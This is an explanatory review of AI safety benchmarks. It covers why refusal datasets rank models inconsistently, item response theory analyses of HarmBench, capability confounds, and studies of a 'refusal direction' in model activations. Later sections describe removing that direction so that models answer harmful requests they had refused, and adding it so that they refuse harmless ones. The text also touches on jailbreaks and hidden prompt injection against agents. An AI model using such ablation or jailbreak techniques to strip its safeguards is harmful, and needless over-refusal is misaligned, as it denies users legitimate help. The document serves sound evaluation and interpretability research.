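| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

HarmBench and AIR-BENCH differ in their taxonomies and in who wrote the requests, but they rank the six models in almost the same order. Only Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro change places, and their scores are close on both datasets. The rank correlation is 0.94, and two unrelated rankings of six models would match this well less than 1% of the time. The differences between the models are large enough to appear on both datasets, but they almost disappear on the Anthropic dataset, where every model scores at least 0.96 and Gemini comes first.

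Models with similar overall scores can still score differently on particular kinds of risk. GPT-5 scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AIR-BENCH only because of system and operational risks, one of the benchmark's four broad areas, where GPT-5 scores 0.98 and Claude 0.81. Claude scores higher on content safety (0.88 to 0.83) and societal risks (0.97 to 0.95), and the two tie on legal and rights-related risks.

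*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five frontier models on five datasets. One guard model scored the answers on ALERT, the Chinese-language Flames, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, while the bias test BBQ has an answer key. GPT-5.2 had the highest average, with 91.6% of its answers safe, but no model led on every dataset. Doubao 1.8, which had the third-highest average, was first on ALERT with 95%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 92% and Gemini 3 Pro with 86%.

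The ALERT test used only 100 requests, so Doubao and GPT-5.2 differ by just three answers, which could easily be chance. BBQ had more effect on the averages because its scores ranged from 45% to 99%, while scores on SORRY-Bench were much closer together. Each average covers five datasets, so a 54-point gap on BBQ moves two models' averages almost 11 points apart, even though BBQ contains no harmful requests to refuse.

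*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models and found larger reversals. Qwen3.5-27B scored highest of all at resisting jailbreaks, with 99.5 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 51.4. The order reversed on nine tests of how models handle harmful content, where GPT-4o averaged 97.5 and Qwen3.5-27B averaged 85.6.

Even among those nine tests, which Deniz and colleagues average into a single "safety alignment" score, the gap between two models can vary widely. Grok 4 scored above 90 on all of them. Its successor, Grok 4.1, scored 97.6 on one test, only two points lower than Grok 4, but 63.5 on another, 28 points lower. The tests use several different judges and moderation tools as well as different requests, so we can't tell from these results whether the gap varies because of the requests or because of the judges and tools.

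Privacy scores in *aiXamine* correlated only weakly with most of its other scores, with an average absolute correlation of 0.13. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's result for privacy looks similar, but privacy means something different in *aiXamine*. Some of its tests check whether a model reproduces email addresses or personal details from its training data, which a model could do without anyone asking it for help with a privacy violation.

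### When benchmarks test different behavior

Disagreement between benchmarks is less surprising when they are designed to measure different things. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four benchmarks for agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10, about what chance would produce (p = 0.94). But the benchmarks cover three separate risks: carrying out harmful tasks, obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document, and pursuing a goal in ways that break the rules. A model that is good at avoiding one of these could still be prone to another.

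*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement among three agent benchmarks, but it also compared two tests that should agree because both concern whether a model goes along with harmful requests. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and the other test used 50 requests from StrongREJECT with three jailbreaks. Across 19 models, scores on the two tests had a rank correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but this is some evidence that a tendency to comply with harmful requests carries over from chat to agents and from one dataset to another.

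The same study shows how misleading a small group of models can be. Across seven models, safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognize harmless agent behavior had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Among random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Many comparisons of safety datasets use seven or fewer models.

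### How many benchmarks would be enough?

Gringras (2026) asked in *Safety Under Scaffolding* whether an average over several benchmarks ranks models dependably. Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores into parts due to the models, the benchmarks, the other test conditions and the combinations of these. It uses those parts to estimate a coefficient, G, which runs from 0 to 1. G is high if the models' average scores would still tell them apart on a different selection of similar tests.

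Gringras collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four benchmarks. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that add steps around a model, such as splitting a question among several copies of it. Excluding one model that had no results on one benchmark, 58.8% of the random variance in average scores came from the interaction between model and benchmark, meaning that models did relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another.

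Gringras also gives a much smaller figure for this interaction, 1.9% of the variation in individual answers. Most of that variation is between questions within the same combination of model, benchmark and scaffold. Averaging over many questions removes most of this variation between questions, so the larger figure is the relevant one for comparing overall scores.

G came to 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as showing "near-zero cross-benchmark generalizability", but its October 2026 version doesn't support such a definite claim. Five models are too few to tell whether an average over these benchmarks is nearly worthless or quite dependable. Gringras estimates that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51, which is still low for deciding whether to release a model.

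The four benchmarks test bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None is a list of harmful requests, so the result is more relevant to averages that combine several kinds of safety than to whether HarmBench and StrongREJECT give similar scores.

### Requests with no innocent reading

The choice of dataset can also change how dangerous an attack appears. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, argue in *ClearHarm* (2025) that existing datasets make some jailbreaks look more effective than they are.

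One objection is that many datasets include requests that a developer might reasonably want a model to answer, such as requests for medical advice or extreme political arguments. Another is that some requests are dual-use. StrongREJECT, for example, includes a request for help with automating hate speech on social media. Most of the answer would be ordinary programming, which a model can properly explain to someone with a harmless purpose. A jailbreak that heavily rewords a request can therefore turn it into one that the model is right to answer, and the scorer will still count the answer as a success.

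ClearHarm has 179 requests for information that Hollinsworth and colleagues consider useful only for causing harm. The requests cover biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons and malicious code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested possible categories, the team chose these five, and the model wrote the requests. In the team's internal tests, many jailbreaks that seemed very effective on existing datasets were significantly less useful for extracting this kind of information. The team names StrongREJECT, Do-Not-Answer and SORRY-Bench as datasets that are easier for attackers.

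The comparison includes no figures, so it is impossible to tell how large the difference was or whether the attacks ranked differently. It also doesn't show that ambiguity caused the difference. ClearHarm differs from the other datasets in topic as well as clarity, and would exclude even an unambiguous request for help with fraud. Developers may train their models especially hard to refuse requests about weapons. A fairer test would compare clear and ambiguous requests about the same harm.

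## Does a single refusal score measure a single thing?

Datasets can rank models differently because one score may mix several tendencies. A model that refuses to help with malware but recites song lyrics on request can get the same HarmBench score as a model that does the opposite. Treating the score as a measure of refusal assumes that one tendency explains most of a model's passes and failures.

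In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used results from HELM Safety, the Stanford benchmark suite, to test the assumption that refusal scores measure a single attribute. They define "harmful refusal" as a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating requests. They thought it a strong candidate for a single attribute because developers deliberately train models to refuse. Following the psychologist Denny Borsboom, they hold that a test can measure an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the test results. Their study examines whether the attribute exists.

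### Three saturated datasets

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports the average of a model's scores on five datasets, chosen to cover six kinds of risk, including violence, fraud and discrimination. One of them, BBQ, tests for bias. The other four could plausibly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful prompts in XSTest.

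Stewart and colleagues used the results HELM had published for 81 models by June 2026. Two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, had rated each answer on a five-point scale, and the team counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it the top rating. The average pass rate was 0.67 on HarmBench and between 0.92 and 0.94 on each of the other datasets. Researchers call the other datasets saturated, because almost every model passes almost every request and the results barely distinguish one model from another. Only HarmBench had enough variation to analyze request by request.

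Including saturated datasets in an average makes models look more alike. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, GPT-5 scores 0.98 and Grok-4 scores 0.84 on HELM Safety overall, but on HarmBench, one of the datasets in that average, they score 0.98 and 0.40. HarmBench alone accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between their overall scores.

A saturated dataset can still reveal some differences between models. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on 1,000 requests from Anthropic Red Team. But a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe answers and 0.999 means one, a difference too large to be chance.

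HarmBench, the dataset by Mazeika and colleagues, may also be nearing saturation. In the same study, 19 models scored at least 0.95 on it, and Stanford's AIMS lab already marks it as saturated. HELM's leaderboard won't show how newer models do, because HELM stopped adding evaluations in June 2026 under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

### Item response theory

A model's pass rates can differ widely between kinds of request. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, many models scored below 0.10 on advice in heavily regulated industries, while nearly all scored above 0.75 on non-consensual nudity. The two categories may still measure the same tendency, because the advice requests may simply be harder to pass, just as some questions on a mathematics exam are harder than others.

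Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, helps to separate these explanations. It treats each model as a test-taker and each request as an exam question. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that model $i$ passes request $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's "ability", meaning its tendency to refuse. The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, so a difficult request is one that even fairly cautious models tend to answer. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point.

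Take two requests that both have a difficulty of 1, and two models with abilities of 0 and 2:

| Request | Discrimination | Chance that the weaker model passes | Chance that the stronger model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | σ(−2) = 12% | σ(2) = 88% |
| B | 0.5 | σ(−0.5) = 38% | σ(0.5) = 62% |

Request A distinguishes the two models much better, although the requests are equally difficult. A plain pass rate gives them the same weight.

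Software estimates these values together by finding the ones that best fit the table of passes and failures. If a single ability per model fits the table well, the requests could all be measuring one tendency. If predictions improve when each model has several abilities, one for each group of requests, a single tendency isn't enough to explain the results.

### One dimension or three?

Stewart and colleagues kept 398 of HarmBench's 400 text requests and grouped them by HarmBench's three types: 199 direct requests, 99 requests with background material and 100 requests for copyrighted text. They fitted one version with a single ability per model and another with a separate ability for each type of request. They fitted each version to 80% of the results and used it to predict the other 20%, repeating this with five random splits.

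They compared the predictions by log-loss,

$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n,$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that the fit had given to what actually happened. Perfect predictions score 0, and confident mistakes are costly. To make the scores easier to read, the last column below converts each one into a typical probability, $e^{-\text{log-loss}}$. The first row is a baseline for someone who knows only that 67% of answers pass.

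| Prediction based on | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate only | 0.634 | 53% |
| One ability (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, by category of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

Three abilities predicted better than one in all five splits. Seven did very slightly better than three, but Stewart and colleagues prefer three because it requires estimating far fewer values. They claim only that one ability is too few, not that three is the true number.

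The best one-ability version has an extra parameter for each request, a minimum chance of passing that applies even to the least cautious model. The ordinary two-parameter version with one ability did far worse, with a log-loss of 0.470. It even did worse than a simpler version in which every request has the same discrimination, which had a log-loss of 0.330. The simpler version is a special case of the two-parameter one, so it shouldn't do better on the data used for fitting, and the software probably failed to find good parameter values. The main result doesn't depend on this fit, because going from one ability to three also lowers the simpler version's log-loss, to 0.263.

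A single ability still accounts for about five-sixths of the improvement over the baseline in the table. The AIMS lab fitted a one-ability version to the same HELM results and tested it on pairs of hidden answers, one a pass and the other a failure. It gave the pass a higher probability in 92% of pairs. So a model with a much higher HarmBench score than another probably does refuse more in general. The score is less reliable for comparing models whose scores are close, or for supporting claims about one kind of request.

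Of the three abilities, copyright was the least correlated with the others. A model's ability on direct requests had a correlation of 0.785 with its ability on requests with background material, but only 0.451 with its ability on copyright. The correlation between copyright and requests with background material was 0.603. Copyright's correlations were also lower in the seven-ability version, running from 0.34 to 0.64 with the other categories of harm, while those among the other categories were mostly between 0.65 and 0.85.

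### Why copyright stands apart

A model can only recite a song it has memorized. Stewart and colleagues argue that copyright results therefore depend mostly on what a model has memorized and less on whether it refuses. A small model that doesn't refuse to recite a novel may still pass because it hasn't memorized the text, while a larger model that has memorized it can pass only by refusing.

This is a plausible explanation, but the study didn't measure memorization. Developers also differ in how seriously they take the legal risk, which could make refusal scores for copyright differ from those for other harms even if every model had memorized the same books. Asking the same models to recite texts that are out of copyright would help settle the question, since they would have no reason to refuse.

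Copyright does not appear to be the whole explanation. Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright requests and used the remaining 298 to compare predictions based on one ability with predictions based on two, one for direct requests and one for requests with background material. Two abilities predicted better in all five splits, with an average log-loss of 0.278 compared with 0.293. The typical probability assigned to the actual outcome rose from about 75% to 76%.

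An improvement this small suggests that the copyright prompts cause most of the separation. The agreement between the five splits is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all divide the same answers. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't establish two distinct attributes. For most purposes, HarmBench without the copyright prompts comes close to measuring one thing.

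### Equally cautious models from different developers

Suppose a mathematics exam includes a question about cricket scores. Pupils who know cricket may do better on it than equally good mathematicians who don't, so the question partly measures knowledge of cricket. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, which means that people from different groups with the same ability have different chances of answering a question correctly.

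Stewart and colleagues looked for this in HarmBench by comparing 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. If a request measures only harmful refusal, two equally cautious models should be equally likely to pass it, whoever built them. The team divided the models into three bands by estimated ability and compared the developers within each band. For each request, they calculated the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio,

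$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s},$$

where $A_s$ and $B_s$ are the numbers of OpenAI models in band $s$ that pass and fail, $C_s$ and $D_s$ are the same for Anthropic, and $N_s$ is the total. If six of eight OpenAI models in a band pass and two of four Anthropic models do, the odds are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and even for Anthropic. With only that band, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

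With hundreds of requests and few models, some large ratios will appear by chance. The team therefore simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference, and flagged only ratios more extreme than the largest ones that usually appeared in the simulations.

Matching models on overall HarmBench ability flagged 13 requests. Matching them separately on direct, background and copyright requests flagged only one. With a second method, the number fell from 17 to 2.

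Mixing different tendencies in one score can produce this pattern. Suppose one developer's models refuse copyright requests unusually often. If one of these models has the same overall score as a rival, it must refuse fewer of the other requests. Models matched on overall score therefore differ on both kinds of request, and matching them within each kind removes the difference.

But the fall could be partly an artifact. The team estimates ability on copyright requests from the same requests it then tests, so a real difference between developers can be counted as a difference in ability. The strict cutoff also hides some of the remaining differences. Under a looser cutoff that considers each request on its own, matching by type reduced the flagged requests from 94 to 50, while chance alone would produce about 20. When the team matched models by category of harm instead, two cybercrime requests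 were flagged even under the strict cutoff.

The comparison doesn't show which developer's models are safer, because the method only flags requests whose results are unusual given a model's ability. Closed models had an average pass rate of 0.776 and open models 0.507, but the method flagged no requests between them because the closed models did better across all the requests.

Stewart and colleagues list several limits. The 81 models are a convenience sample, chosen because HELM had tested them. Models from one developer share training methods, so 11 Anthropic models provide less evidence than 11 unrelated ones would. The developer groups are also small. The results depend on two judge models, and a refusal counts as a failure if either judge rates it four out of five. If the judges rate one developer's style of refusal higher, that alone could make some requests look unusual.

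The audit also covers HarmBench only as HELM uses it, with requests sent without a jailbreak. Resistance to jailbreaks could be yet another tendency. When Kaiyom and colleagues added machine-generated attack text to the requests, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.90 to 0.60, well below GPT-4o mini's, which fell only from 0.85 to 0.77.

### A general readiness to refuse

In a larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight datasets and estimated each model's ability on each dataset separately. They then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying factors that could explain the correlations between datasets. For the 134 models with complete results, one factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

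The study provides good evidence that some datasets measure the same refusal tendency. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89. Ten HarmBench requests, chosen to suit each model, reproduced the full HarmBench ranking with a correlation of at least 0.92. The study used only 296 HarmBench requests, which suggests it left out the copyright requests. If so, its results fit well with what Stewart and colleagues found after removing them.

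However, models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. Scores on both datasets had strong negative correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where a model does well by avoiding over-refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the factor "refusal strictness". A high score on it could come from recognizing harm well or from refusing anything suspicious.

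Other refusal datasets didn't follow this factor so closely. Do-Not-Answer grouped with TruthfulQA, the test of popular falsehoods, in a factor almost unrelated to refusal strictness. AdvBench grouped with a dataset of health questions in a third factor, which the team named "contextual harm", though the name fits AdvBench poorly because its prompts are one-line commands. Of the eight datasets, the study scored only these two by matching phrases, so the factor may partly reflect that scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the factor names only summarize which datasets group together, and that they can't clearly decide between two factors and three.

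### Do safety scores track general capability?

A safety score could also rise because a model has become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting such improvement as progress on safety. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results into one capability score that captured 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on safety benchmarks, where higher always meant safer.

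| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (popular falsehoods) | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information to answer | 0.77 |
| HarmBench with an automated jailbreak (GCG) | −0.28 |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| BBQ, questions without enough information | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with another automated jailbreak (TAP) | −0.43 |
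| Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons) | −0.88 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. HELM Safety's average is also affected, because it includes accuracy across both kinds of BBQ question.

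On HarmBench, by contrast, more capable models did slightly worse under jailbreaks, although with only 26 models, correlations of around −0.3 could easily be chance. As Ren and colleagues also point out, a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, because random scores would have one too.

Those models are now old, but later results also suggest that capability is a poor guide to whether a model goes along with harm. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models as agents with tools, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues compared models' knowledge with their safety on the StrongREJECT jailbreak test. The correlation was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60 for the larger group. Among the more knowledgeable models, safety on this test ranged from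 0.45 to 0.99. Knowledge may help a little, but it doesn't explain most of the variation in safety.

### How the metric changes the answer

Wang and colleagues also found that the link with capability can depend on how researchers calculate a score from the same answers. Their example is R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its main metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches).

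A program that labels every record "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, $\pi$. Its score is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. On a dataset where 80% of the records were unsafe, the same program would score 0.89.

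F1 gives no direct credit for recognizing safe records. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly identified 97% of them, the highest share of any model, but its F1 was 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, so the program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

The choice of metric also changed how closely R-Judge appeared to track capability, so a researcher could use the same answers to argue that it mostly measures capability or that it hardly does. Across 20 models, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated at 0.76 with F1 and 0.71 with balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model recognized as safe.

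Lack of capability can also make a model look safe. The AgentHarm score that Wang and colleagues used depends only on task completion, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score (0.89) of 18 models and one of the lowest scores on a test of graduate-level science. On R-Judge, it recognized only 4% of the safe records as safe. Its AgentHarm score could reflect refusals, failed attempts or both.

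## Does a refusal mechanism found with one dataset hold for others?

A model's scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench partly reflect a general readiness to refuse. Researchers have looked for the source of that readiness in the model's activations, and their best-known finding is that refusal depends on a single direction. Finding this direction requires a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and many studies have used the same few datasets. It is therefore unclear whether the direction controls refusal in general or depends on the requests the researchers chose.

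### Finding a direction by subtraction

A chat model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions.

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a set of harmful requests, $H$, and a set of harmless ones, $S$, through the model. For each request $p$, they record the activation $\mathbf{x}(p)$ of one particular token. They then average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other:

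$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H}\mathbf{x}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S}\mathbf{x}(p).$$

This method, called difference-in-means, produces a vector $\mathbf{r}$ that points from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. The formula doesn't isolate harm or refusal, so any average difference between the two sets affects the direction, including topic, length and tone.

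An invented example with two numbers per activation shows how much the choice of requests can matter. Suppose the first number rises with how criminal a request sounds, and the second with how much harm an answer could do. The last column gives each direction's cosine similarity to the one in the first row. Cosine similarity is 0 for directions at right angles and negative for directions further apart.

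| Harmful set (average) | Harmless set (average) | Direction | Similarity to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt requests (5, 4) | Everyday requests (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 1 |
| Neutrally worded requests (1, 4) | Everyday requests (1, 1) | (0, 3) | 0.6 |
| Blunt requests (5, 4) | Alarming but harmless requests (5, 1) | (0, 3) | 0.6 |
| Neutrally worded requests (1, 4) | Alarming but harmless requests (5, 1) | (−4, 3) | −0.28 |

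The direction in the first row depends more on wording than on harm. Replacing either set so that the wording matches produces a direction that depends only on harm. In the last row, the harmless requests sound more criminal than the harmful ones, so the direction partly points away from criminal-sounding language. Each direction separates the averages of the two sets that produced it, and real activations have no labels showing what each number represents, so a researcher with only one pair of sets would have no reason to suspect a problem.

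### One direction in thirteen models

The single-direction result comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, HarmBench and TDC2023, the competition dataset that HarmBench's builders partly imitated. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used 128 requests of each kind to calculate candidate directions at many layers and tokens, then another 32 of each to pick the candidate that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

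When they then added the direction to a model's activations, the model refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, by deleting the part of each activation that lies along it, models answered harmful requests that they had previously refused. These tests show that the direction has a causal effect on refusal.

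"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested removing the refusal direction on JailbreakBench, after filtering out any overlap with the requests used to find it. The test requests were new, but many resembled the earlier ones because JailbreakBench takes almost half of its requests from the same datasets. Success on JailbreakBench is therefore weak evidence that the direction also covers requests without cue words or requests from real conversations.

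Arditi and colleagues call their finding an existence proof and say that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does. It could represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. Removing it from the largest model of each family lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, by between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points, while results on general knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed about the same. They suggest that accuracy fell on TruthfulQA because it covers topics close to those that models refuse, such as stereotypes and conspiracy theories.

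### The same recipe in later studies

Several later studies follow the method closely. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) takes 128 harmful requests from the same four datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, and uses another 32 of each to choose the direction. *Silenced Biases* (2025) samples 128 requests from each of Arditi's two training sets. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 requests from AdvBench and 450 from Alpaca.

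Researchers who change the harmful requests often still use Alpaca for the harmless ones. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of how one open model develops during training, calculates a separate direction for each of several kinds of harm but uses Alpaca as the harmless set for all of them, so any peculiarity of Alpaca's instructions will affect every direction.

Studies that share a recipe are easier to compare, but they don't confirm one another's results on new kinds of data. The recipe can also affect how other datasets are judged. *Silenced Biases* estimates how harmful benchmarks are by measuring how closely their prompts' activations match the refusal direction. A benchmark could score high just because its prompts resemble AdvBench's, or low because it covers a different sort of harm.

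Another approach is to use carefully matched prompts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses 213 groups of four to compare refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. Each group includes controls for checking whether shared prompt templates could explain a similarity between the two.

### Eleven sets of prompts

The most direct test of whether the direction changes with the dataset comes from Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They built 11 sets of prompts from four datasets:

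- one set of generally harmful requests from WildGuardMix
- four from SORRY-Bench, covering hate speech, crimes and torts, inappropriate topics, and unqualified advice
- five from CoCoNot, covering harmful requests, incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as human
- one from XSTest, which supplied both the harmful and the harmless prompts

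For each set, the team calculated a direction from 32 prompts that a model shouldn't simply go along with and 32 harmless ones. The ten sets from WildGuardMix, SORRY-Bench and CoCoNot used harmless prompts from the same pool, so differences between their directions come mainly from the other 32 prompts in each set. The team ran its experiments on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, and compared the directions with one another on Gemma.

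| Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one source | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| The five sets of harmful content | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| CoCoNot's four sets unrelated to safety | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| Harmful content against CoCoNot's four other sets | 0.13 to 0.72 |

The five harmful sets are those from WildGuardMix, CoCoNot's harmful requests, and SORRY-Bench's hate speech, crimes and inappropriate topics.

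Joad and colleagues describe the typical similarity between sets as 0.4 to 0.6, and conclude that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions. Across all 55 pairs, however, similarity ranges from −0.06 to 0.92, with a median of 0.57, and 26 pairs are above 0.6. Much of the variation arises because the study includes harmless requests, such as incomplete questions. Models decline these because they can't answer them, rather than to avoid helping with a crime.

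For harmful content alone, the average similarity is 0.79. That is high, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0, but it is clearly lower than the similarity between repeated samples from one source. Some of those samples overlapped because SORRY-Bench has only 50 hate-speech requests, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14. But WildGuardMix has hundreds of harmful prompts, and its samples matched just as well, at 0.98.

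Changing the dataset sometimes made little difference. The direction from CoCoNot's harmful requests matched the three directions from SORRY-Bench's at 0.82 to 0.89, about as well as those three matched one another. The WildGuardMix direction matched those four at only 0.65 to 0.73, although it also came from harmful requests and used the same harmless pool.

The team calculated one direction from a pool of almost 20,000 prompts and another from XSTest's labelled prompts, so both the harmful and the harmless prompts differed. Both directions came from comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered, but their similarity averaged only 0.70. Directions calculated from just 32 prompts of each kind in the large pool had a similarity of over 0.9 to the full pool's direction, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the difference between the two datasets' directions.

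### Adding any of the directions

Directions that point different ways could still have the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested this by adding each direction to a model's activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose the prompts so that the unmodified model would refuse 50 of each kind.

Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones when any of the 11 directions was added. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly except with the direction from incomplete requests, which raised Llama's refusals to only 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of harmless ones, and left Qwen's at around half. The team concludes that the directions act as a single "control knob" for whether a model refuses.

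This conclusion depends partly on how hard the team pushed the model along each direction. When a model refuses nearly everything, the directions can't look very different from one another. In the study's results for Gemma with a moderate push, all 11 directions led the model to refuse between 91% and 99% of harmful prompts. But the share of harmless prompts it refused was 38% with three of the CoCoNot directions and 82% with the one from SORRY-Bench's advice requests. The choice of prompts used to find the direction therefore matters to anyone who wants to strengthen refusals without causing many needless ones.

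The directions also changed the reasons models gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model under the direction from CoCoNot's unsupported tasks replied that it had no body and couldn't interact with the physical world. Under a SORRY-Bench direction, it replied that stealing was wrong. A judge model sorted the reasons given for refusing 25 harmful prompts under each direction. On Gemma, the directions from unsupported tasks and from questions that treat the model as human produced only refusals about the model's limitations. Llama was less consistent, and its most common reason under the direction from questions that treat the model as human was still safety. A follow-up on Gemma, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), measures how far such styles carry over to requests for the model's hidden instructions.

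Joad and colleagues considered whether these differences might come from topic instead of the kind of refusal. A language model labelled the topic of every prompt, and each set covered many topics. They then had a model rewrite prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, and recalculated the directions. One rewrite raised the number of refusals citing the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three others increased the intended kind of refusal by only 4 to 7 out of 50, which could easily be chance, and two did not increase it. The evidence that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing is therefore mixed.

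The team used a sparse autoencoder to explain why different directions have similar effects. This tool breaks an activation down into a few active features out of a possible 16,384. For each set of prompts, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. All 11 lists shared between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer. This suggests a shared core, but lists that long may include many features that hardly separate the prompts, and those could overlap for other reasons.

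### Removing a direction

The results of removing a direction are harder to interpret, because the main text doesn't fully match the appendix. In the main text, Joad and colleagues report that removing a direction based on harmful content ended most refusals of harmful requests but left many refusals of CoCoNot's other requests, often 30% to 50%. They also report that directions from a single set transferred poorly to prompts from the other sets, while a direction from a mixture of all 11 transferred broadly.

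The table below combines figures from the main text and the appendix. It shows the percentage of prompts from a common pool that a model refused before the removal but not after it.

| Source of the direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, as one of the 11 sets | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| XSTest, as one of the 11 sets | 91.8 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| WildGuardMix, a separate curated sample | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
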